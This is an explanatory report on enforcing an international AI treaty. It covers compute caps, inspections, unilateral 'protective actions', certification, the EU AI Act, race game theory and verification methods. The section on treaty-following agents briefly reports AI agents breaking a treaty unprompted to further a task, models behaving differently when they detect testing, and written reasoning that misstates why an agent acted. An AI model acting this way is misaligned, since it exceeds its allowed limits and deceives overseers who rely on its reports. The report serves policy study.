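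Another version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the same danger. Its Council has fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and the parties elect the other ten. A conference of all parties, each with one vote, sets policy and the budget.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) discusses an international monopoly, which would concentrate power even further by giving one organisation control of the most advanced AI. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a system of national limits, though states might lose some sovereignty. But a government or faction that captured the organisation would gain the technology itself, whereas capturing an inspectorate would mostly give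 it information and influence over the rules.

### A complaint about an undeclared data centre

Suppose an engineer tells a government that a neighbouring country is hiding 1,000 H100 chips in a warehouse. Both countries are parties to MIRI's November draft, and neither is on the Council. The chips would have cost about $31 million in 2025. If they ran at the speed the drafters assume, they could complete a training run as large as the draft's cap in about twelve days.

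The first government sends its concern to the neighbour, the Director-General and the Council. The neighbour must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the neighbour replies that the chips are broken and awaiting disposal, the breach might look minor, but this is no defence, because broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction.

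The complaining government doesn't believe the explanation and asks the Council for help. The Council can share what it knows, order more documents or hold closed technical sessions. It can also call a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The draft sets no deadline for the Council to choose among these options. Once the Council calls an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments must accept the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors to save time.

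The inspectors find the chips working. They report only what is relevant to the agreement, and the Council then decides whether there was a violation. It can order extra monitoring, make the country give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. If the United States and China agreed at every stage, a decision might take less than two weeks.

That would be very fast for an international organisation, but the run in the warehouse could have finished before the engineer spoke to anyone. The deadlines would be more useful against a larger project. A run a hundred times the size of the cap would take the same chips more than three years, and a government that wanted to finish sooner would need a much bigger site, which would be harder to hide.

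Most of this procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets a party ask another for an explanation, but allows ten days for the reply. Its Executive Council can help settle disputes and recommend collective measures, and it brings grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The convention also encourages parties to use the International Court of Justice where appropriate. MIRI's draft gives courts no role, so its Council both investigates and decides cases.

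Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 Council members vote within twelve hours to stop it. MIRI's draft adapts this rule but almost reverses it, allowing an inspection only if every Council member agrees.

This matters most if the warehouse is in the United States or China. The accused government could then veto the inspection, and later the finding that it had broken the agreement, because the draft does not require it to stand aside. The technical body must still give everything it has learned to both powers, which also run their own verification programmes. It would be a useful channel for information between them, but it could not rule on their compliance. The draft therefore rates a capital D for delegation by most countries but only a small d for the two leading ones.

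The fifteen-member version requires only a majority vote to approve an inspection, so an accused power could not block one alone. But this version would give the United States and China less reason to join.

### Protective actions

If the Council is deadlocked, Article XII of the draft lets individual countries act without it. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules may take "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, and they can target a country that never signed.

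Under the article, an action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

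The drafters include all this because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one, and because written limits may prevent abuse. Ordinary sanctions let a violator go on using what it has built. Destroying chips would address that weakness, but it would not help much if the violator had already copied the model elsewhere.

The main danger is that a state could act on poor evidence or use the article as an excuse. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Even the twelve-day run in the warehouse would therefore meet the first test for an attack, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality could rule one out. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

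The legal basis is also weak. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers threats that have not yet materialised. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, and a country that never signed the agreement has not consented to being attacked under it.

### Certifying whole countries

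*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI rules through trade instead of force. An International AI Organization would certify governments, not companies or individual AI projects. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country, and could also stop selling it AI chips.

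The model comes from the regulation of aviation, shipping and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks treat business from those countries with extra caution.

National regulators would still deal with AI companies directly. Trager and colleagues think this would reassure countries with leading developers, which might fear that foreign inspectors would steal technology. A regulator that already knew a company could also respond quickly to a violation. Poorer countries could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, which would be cheaper than building their own agencies.

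Under the plan, a country might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. This requirement is meant to address the free-rider problem. In the earlier example with ten states, none would accept a loss of 5 units to impose sanctions. But if refusing meant losing its certificate, and with it trade worth 20 units, a state would rather accept the loss of 5. States could then avoid enforcement only by refusing together. They might well do so if the violator were the United States or China, because a large group of refusing countries could keep trading with one another.

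Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban. An engineer may have used AI to help design a car or write payroll software, and nothing in the finished product shows which model the engineer used. Restricting chip exports would be easier, since few companies make the most advanced chips, but it would do little harm to a country that makes its own.

Withdrawing a certificate punishes a whole economy, possibly for one company's conduct, so officials would face pressure to overlook problems in important markets. Trager and colleagues want the board to include technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without frontier developers, partly to stop governments from using the organisation for unrelated political ends. Such a board might reduce the pressure on officials but would not remove it.

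Their plan also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for the armed forces or intelligence services. They expect agreement on military AI to be slower and harder, so it makes sense to start with civilian AI, where private companies do most of the leading work. But the exemption would be a serious gap in a compute cap, because a government could move its largest training runs into a military agency.

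Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give authority to existing institutions. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and of developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network could start work sooner than a new organisation, but its members are government bodies and might be lenient with their own country's companies. The institutes' tests are also limited. The British institute has warned that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so a developer facing a pause could reasonably dispute the evidence.

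### Review and arbitration under the United Nations

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a body that would include every country from the start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the project's two leaders, also worked on the certification plan.

The paper recommends a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would regularly review whether countries and international organisations were keeping their commitments, and publish the results. A separate procedure would offer mediation and binding arbitration to governments, companies, researchers and the public. The design draws on the World Trade Organization's reviews and dispute settlement and on the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a crisis, countries could jointly suspend risky experiments,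 halt the deployment of an AI model or freeze funds.

The paper gives little detail on how any of this would work, and doesn't explain who would appoint the arbitrators, how many votes an emergency measure would need or what would happen if a government ignored a ruling. It proposes deterring violations by linking them to a country's reputation, which is much closer to the managerial approach than to MIRI's. It also criticises export controls and exclusive groups of states, the tools that make certification effective. A General Assembly mandate would give small countries a voice they lack in MIRI's draft, but it would not by itself give anyone power over the leading developers.

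All these plans would risk capture by industry. The World Internet Conference paper warns that large technology companies may gain too much influence over regulators, yet its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE. Two of the people behind the certification plan worked at Microsoft. These ties show how much governments depend on companies for expertise, though they don't make either plan wrong.

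According to the paper, binding duties would come gradually, through later conventions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also proposed a gradual approach, in which an organisation would begin as a forum for policy debate and take on more regulation as support grew, because states would at first be reluctant to delegate decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) divides the process into five phases, from the first evaluations of frontier models to trial inspections of data centres. MIRI's researchers also describe a gradual route, starting with joint declarations and limited disclosures by the United States and China.

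If the body starts small, its staff can gain experience before anyone relies on their judgement. But it then needs its members' consent for each increase in its authority, and the states it would restrain have the most reason to refuse.

### What the staff would do

Most of the treaty body's work would be routine. Under MIRI's draft, governments update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days, and someone has to compare them with sales records and earlier reports. The technical body approves every transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, normally with 14 days' notice. It also certifies the destruction of old chips, tests models and receives reports from whistleblowers. Its research division answers researchers who are unsure whether a project is allowed.

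Approving training runs would probably take the most effort. For each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and give the staff access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the site. At the speed assumed earlier, the 1,000 chips in the warehouse could complete the smallest of these runs in about three hours, so developers could produce requests much faster than inspectors could review them. The drafters would allow a presumption of approval for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and this presumption might have to apply widely.

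Two existing organisations give an idea of what a strong treaty body might cost. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and a budget of somewhat more than €80 million a year. It checks governments' declarations, inspects chemical plants, runs a laboratory and helps countries write the laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The IAEA's safeguards department, which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 800 staff and monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It receives roughly €160 million a year from the agency's regular budget, plus voluntary contributions.

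Together, the two cost less each year than 10,000 H100 chips did in 2025, and the largest AI data centres contain the equivalent of more than 100,000. Money should therefore not be a serious obstacle to an AI inspectorate of similar size. But the IAEA's workload may be a misleading guide to that of an AI inspectorate. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the IAEA monitors largely regional powers, and the great powers have not accepted monitoring as invasive. An AI body would have to do most of its work in the United States and China.

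Finding staff could be harder than finding money. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and an inspector who reads training code needs similar skills. Inspectors hired from those companies might treat former colleagues gently and hope to return to better-paid jobs. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years' service, which makes it harder for a permanent clique to form but means it regularly loses experienced people.

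In MIRI's draft, only the Council members pay into the budget, so the United States or China could cripple the technical body by withholding its share. The version with fifteen Council members spreads the cost across all parties.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has a central body that can enforce AI rules across 27 countries. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the other rules, including those on high-risk uses such as hiring.

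A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it becomes clear that it will. The law presumes that such models could cause widespread harm. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can then require safety measures, or order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A developer might accept that fine to gain a lead over its rivals, so the power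 to remove a model from the market may be the better deterrent.

Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it can be slow. In a competition case over Google's shopping service, the Commission opened its investigation in 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. It is too early to know whether cases under the AI Act will move faster.

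The Act also shows that a strong enforcer cannot stop legislators from postponing the rules. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect six days before the first date moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The delay did not cover the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

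A global treaty body would lack much of what makes the EU's system work. EU law overrides national law, and judges in every member state have to apply it. The Court of Justice can hear a case against a government without its consent. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the disciplining of judges. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. An AI agency would have no such funds to withhold from the United States or China.

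The EU's member governments also give up relatively little when the AI Office acts against a frontier developer, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Those companies comply partly to keep access to a market of about 450 million people. A global body would have to restrain companies based in its most powerful member states. It might also have to stop a government's own project. The AI Office cannot do that if the project is purely military, because the AI Act exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes.

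## The view that an AI agreement could hold without punishment

A treaty body's inability to punish the United States or China would matter less if neither country wanted to break the agreement. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this could be true of an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think a race would be so dangerous that a well-informed government would rather hold back, provided its rivals did too. Governments would then need to reassure one another more than threaten one another.

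### Why a race might be a trust dilemma

The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

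One danger is that a rival would attack first, as Patell and Guest also fear. Better security would not remove this danger. If spies could steal the technology, neither side would get far ahead, so stopping them would give the country that was behind more reason to attack.

The government that built the system could also lose control of it, since an AI that could defeat every army could defeat that government too. Such a large advantage would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time for safety work. Even if the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take power at home.

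For governments that accept all this, the race is a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the one over tariff cuts, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in both situations. The trust dilemma payoffs are Katzke and Futerman's, and the prisoner's dilemma changes one of them from 2 to 12.

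| The state's choice | Trust dilemma: rival restrains | Trust dilemma: rival races | Prisoner's dilemma: rival restrains | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

(Their matrix describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the more usual order, restraint would always pay and there would be no dilemma.)

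In the trust dilemma, the state does best by copying its rival, but it doesn't have to be very sure what the rival will do. If p is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think monitoring could be far from perfect and still be enough.

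The 11 per cent depends on numbers they chose for illustration. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, so it builds. Monitoring would change that decision only if it made the United States more than 90 per cent confident that China was not building it.

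"Without punishment" is also a slight exaggeration. Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of war might be enough to enforce a treaty, and by Downs's broad definition that fear is a penalty. Their claim is that the treaty need not organise the penalties. The fear may also be weaker than they think. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

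### How much danger would be enough

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate how dangerous a race would have to look. Two blocs have an agreement, and each values the existing balance of power at 1. Winning a race is worth U. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides. If one bloc cheats, the other finds out and starts racing too. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability q. Keeping the agreement pays when

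U × q × (1 − p) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, restraint is the better choice as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie round this to 75 per cent in their main text. A threshold of exactly 75 per cent would require a risk of just over 11 per cent.

The paper contains two slips, neither of which affects this result. The main text requires winning to be worth at least 1.5, but this should be at most 1.5, as in the appendix, because a bigger prize makes cheating more tempting. The appendix gives 1/U, where U is the value of winning, as the risk above which restraint is the better choice however likely the cheater is to win. Setting q, the cheater's chance of winning, to 1 in the formula shows that the threshold should be 1 − 1/U. As the prize rises from 1.5 to 10, the correct threshold rises from 33 to 90 per cent,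 but the printed one falls from 67 to 10 per cent, which would mean that governments find bigger prizes easier to resist.

The next table uses the corrected formula to show the smallest risk of catastrophe that would keep a government from cheating.

| Value of winning (existing balance = 1) | Cheater wins 50% of the time | Cheater wins 75% of the time | Cheater wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
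| 1.5 | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% | 89% |

The value of winning matters most. The formula multiplies it by the cheater's chance of winning, but that chance can only double, from 50 to 100 per cent, while the value of winning could vary much more. Aarne and Petrie put it near 1 for a government content with its present position, and between 2 and 10 for one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, but a more ambitious government would need to be far more frightened to keep to the agreement.

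They also admit that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as equal to catastrophe, since most states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If the loser kept half the value of the existing balance, the risk needed in the 75 per cent case would rise from 11 to 20 per cent.

The 10 per cent risk is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that. Their reasoning seems fair, but the formula depends on what governments believe, and they may not agree with the researchers.

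*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, also puts the threshold at 10 per cent, but mostly by coincidence. In its model, a state that builds while its rival pauses is certain to win the race. Restraint is then the better choice if the risk of catastrophe exceeds the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. In Aarne and Petrie's example, catastrophe is only twice as bad, so the essay's formula would put the threshold at 33 per cent. They get a lower figure because their cheater might lose the race.

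### When one side is behind

Both calculations treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead. Each state either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but it is more likely to do so if it races.

In one version of the model, the winner takes everything and the better-placed state usually wins. By the model's formulas, two equal states will race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above that range, each would pause even if the other raced.

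Now suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. The other state can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. It will do so unless catastrophe is at least about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader has little to gain from racing, so it will pause whatever its rival does once catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good. If both governments thought catastrophe was twice as bad as a safe win was good, the leader would pause and the other would race, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. This result suggests that an agreement between unequal powers may need to offer the weaker one something besides safety.

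There is also a commitment problem here, because a lead that makes a state cautious today could make it ambitious after a power shift.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) seems to contradict all this, but its model addresses a narrower question. In the model, one of two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people at most or all important mental work), and the countries choose only whether to hurry. They tend to hurry if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable if the risks look larger. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to favour speed until coordination rests on common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each government understands them and knows that the other does too. Katzke and Futerman, by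 contrast, assume that governments already understand the dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also by a RAND author, found that adding existential risks that build up over time to its model could make cooperation possible.

### Chips with jointly held keys

Technology might make an agreement hold even when governments are less frightened. Aarne and Petrie's paper describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a security processor that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. Under what they call a ruleset-based agreement, the processor would block forbidden computations. For example, it might block the training of a model above a compute cap unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

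The processor would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large share of them, had signed the update with their secret cryptographic keys. No government could then lift the limits on its chips by itself. A government could start making chips without the processor, but that would take time and give the other parties a chance to react.

Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after only a month at first, so that nobody could keep using an old version. But if the parties failed to agree on the next update, every chip would lock, so any party whose signature was required could threaten to shut down the whole AI industry. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single party extend the old rules, but then a government could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly keep some of its data centres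 on the old ones. They suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, or storing each key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the device's details to further research.

A simpler design would use the processors only to report what the chips had done, and leave the response to governments. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that found a way around them could race while its rivals were still restricted, whereas with reporting alone the rivals could start racing as soon as they found out. In the table above, with winning worth 1.5, raising the cheater's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent raises the risk needed from zero to 26 per cent. But a reporting agreement leaves everyone with large stocks of unrestricted chips, so if it collapsed, the race could restart at full speed.

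Companies already make some of the parts, such as security modules and tamper-resistant hardware, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra offer designs that others can check. But these mostly commercial products protect against weaker attackers than a government with a national laboratory. Rivals would also worry about hidden flaws. Some people suspect, for instance, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One solution would be to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differed.

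The parties would still need a casing that both sides trusted, a register of chips and factories, and people to watch the production lines. Testing a small sample of finished devices would help but would not be enough, because inspectors who examined one in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. The agreement would also have to deal with the powerful chips already sold without the processor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the use of chip controls for a long halt among the open research questions. A treaty could fund research into joint control of the world's AI chips, but negotiators cannot yet rely on such control.

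### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Limits on training would not stop a government from misusing the AI it already had. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty limits into AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an instruction would breach a treaty that the parties had chosen for this purpose.

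Suppose an official told such an agent to split a large training run between two data centres so that each half stayed below a compute cap. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of an arbitration body attached to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the likelihood exceeded an agreed level. It might also suggest a smaller run.

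The proposal responds to a weakness that ordinary AI agents could introduce into many treaties. When a government orders its staff to violate an agreement, some may object, talk to journalists or fear prosecution. An AI agent loyal only to the government would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without an order because doing so helped with its task, and other countries would have trouble telling whether anyone had ordered it to.

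AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and AI has become fairly good at international law. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest for law students, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, and a few were nearly perfect. The judges praised the submissions' organisation more than their legal analysis. More seriously, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of why it accepted or refused an order. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

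Newer models will probably make fewer legal mistakes, but that would not prove to a rival that a government's agents follow treaties and would keep doing so. The government could show inspectors one set of agents and secretly use another. Chips that report which model they are running could supply part of the proof, so this proposal may depend on hardware that nobody has built yet. It also covers only agents that states deploy, whereas private companies train most of the largest models. Treaty-following agents would be at best a useful extra safeguard for a compute cap.

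### When the shared fear is missing

The trust dilemma exists only if each government believes the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would pursue the right goals. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful and cite growing public and official concern since 2023. But one of their main examples is President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in 2025.

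Governments can also agree about the danger and still misjudge each other. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who race because they think China is racing are making a mistake, and China may then feel forced to join in. The American belief would then be true, and neither side could safely stop alone. Some officials might knowingly accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

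A government may instead believe that it can win safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give developers time to work on safety before going further. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their formula omits this possibility, because it assumes the same risk however far ahead the cheater is. In their model, a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1.5 will hold back if the risk is above 26 per cent. If it could use its lead to cut the risk to 5 per cent, cheating would be worth about 1.28 and would again be the better choice. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China accepting American dominance without attacking, and on the US government using its lead to work on safety. These are good reasons to doubt the plan, but a confident government might still try it.

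Most existing AI rules deal with ordinary harms rather than a shared catastrophe. A government that ignores a treaty's privacy rules mainly harms its own population, and may save its companies money. Other governments would have little reason to see this as a threat to their survival, so the violation would not start a race that the violator feared. Katzke and Futerman do not claim that their argument covers such rules. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and AI will spread through the whole economy. A treaty on privacy or discrimination would still need assistance, public pressure or penalties. Treaty-following agents might prevent some violations, but a government that did not care about the rules would have little reason to use them.

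## Whether violations can be detected in time

When a government breaks a treaty's privacy rules, the people it harms can complain, but perhaps nobody outside the project will know if it trains a model above a compute cap. This is a problem for every view described so far. A treaty body can't ask a state to explain a violation that the body hasn't noticed, and penalties deter less the longer a violation goes undetected. Even rivals who fear a race need some sign that the other side is holding back.

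### What would have to be checked

A compute cap limits a quantity, so checking it is mostly accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work. Inspectors locate the AI chips and set aside any that could not contribute to a large training run. The operator logs what each remaining chip did, and the inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can. The operator passes if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few to add up to a violation.

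Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100 chips and the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed assumed in the earlier warehouse example, a run of that size takes about 2.8 million chip-hours. The data centre has 14.4 million chip-hours in thirty days, so the operator must account for about 81 per cent of them to rule out such a run. If the run could last a year, the share would rise to 98 per cent.

A testing duty requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Checking that a test report exists is easy, but it is harder to confirm that the developer tested the same model it released without exposing the developer's secrets or the tester's. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. That would not settle the scientific question of whether the tests measure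 the right things. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work still calls evaluating frontier models a difficult problem. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favours replicable tests by third parties, so that a doubtful government could at least check whether it got the same result.

A ban on certain kinds of training, such as training AI systems to do AI research, is probably the hardest of these rules to check, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one can use the same chips for the same number of hours and differ only in purpose. Inspectors would have to read code, look at training data and ask staff what a project was for.

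Stricter rules can be easier to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares a rule that chips may only run approved models with one that allows training up to a limit. Lui thinks the limit is arguably harder to verify, although it would let some useful work continue. Shutting the chips down altogether is the easiest rule to check, but it is also the most expensive.

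*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) finds similar variation in how verifiable whole agreements are. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, because such projects normally keep their members informed. Rules about what data centres compute are not verifiable today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would still be only partly verifiable by then. These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including fast progress in algorithms and heavy use of AI by armed forces.

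### What each method can show

Most of the lead times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. These estimates assume strong political support, and nobody has yet been able to test that assumption.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each AI chip and where it should be | Under a year |
| Data-centre declarations | Which sites a government acknowledges, and their capacity | Possible now, but they need outside checks |
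| On-site inspectors | Whether the declared chips are present and, with more access, what staff do with them | Under a year to count chips; under two for joint control of the gates |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What a project is for, and whether a declaration is false | Quick to set up, but results are unpredictable |
| Intelligence | Large building projects, power supplies and possible undeclared sites | In use now |
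| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years |
| Monitoring of computations | Whether a run kept to the rules, ideally without revealing its contents | One to three years for add-on devices; longer for new chips |

A registry is easiest to keep for new chips. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Governments should be able to trace more than outside researchers, since they can order companies to open their sales records.

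Inspectors can compare declarations with those records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a science brief, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Inspectors could visit a declared site, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring by itself. Remote video inspection, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests for exported chips, could save some journeys. The paper also points out that export controls would be a useful trial for a later AI agreement.

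Whistleblowers can report on intentions, which cameras cannot record. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective for a wide range of rules. Harack and colleagues are more cautious and would not make an agreement depend on human testimony, though they consider it a useful second source of evidence that governments could organise quickly. They give intelligence a similar supporting role. Satellites and spies can reveal the broad outline of a rival's investment and expose false declarations, but are unlikely to account reliably for every computation in its data centres.

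To check computations without exposing them, Harack and colleagues propose a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Trusted hardware in the operator's data centre turns the code and data of each run into a short string, called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the data, but the operator cannot later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
2. The operator later sends the original code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and continue to guard.
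3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the string and test whether the run followed the rules.
4. The other side receives the result and nothing else.

Some leading chips already have features that could produce the commitments. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic ran approved code on one another's private data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely now for commercial models. He would not trust it with state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

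The alternative is to put the trusted hardware in the network cables and switches instead of the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might do this in as little as several months of focused work, but they leave open how costly and difficult it would be at full scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace* reports on a pilot with one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds this equipment and so has a stake in its success, but even it says the work is still at the pilot stage.

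### How much warning

Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that monitors provide information but no warning if they find a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. How much warning they can give depends heavily on the level of the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals whose caps differ by a factor of a thousand. The next table shows roughly what a four-month run at each cap would need, again at the speed assumed for the warehouse.

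| Proposed cap (FLOP) | H100 chips needed for four months | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |

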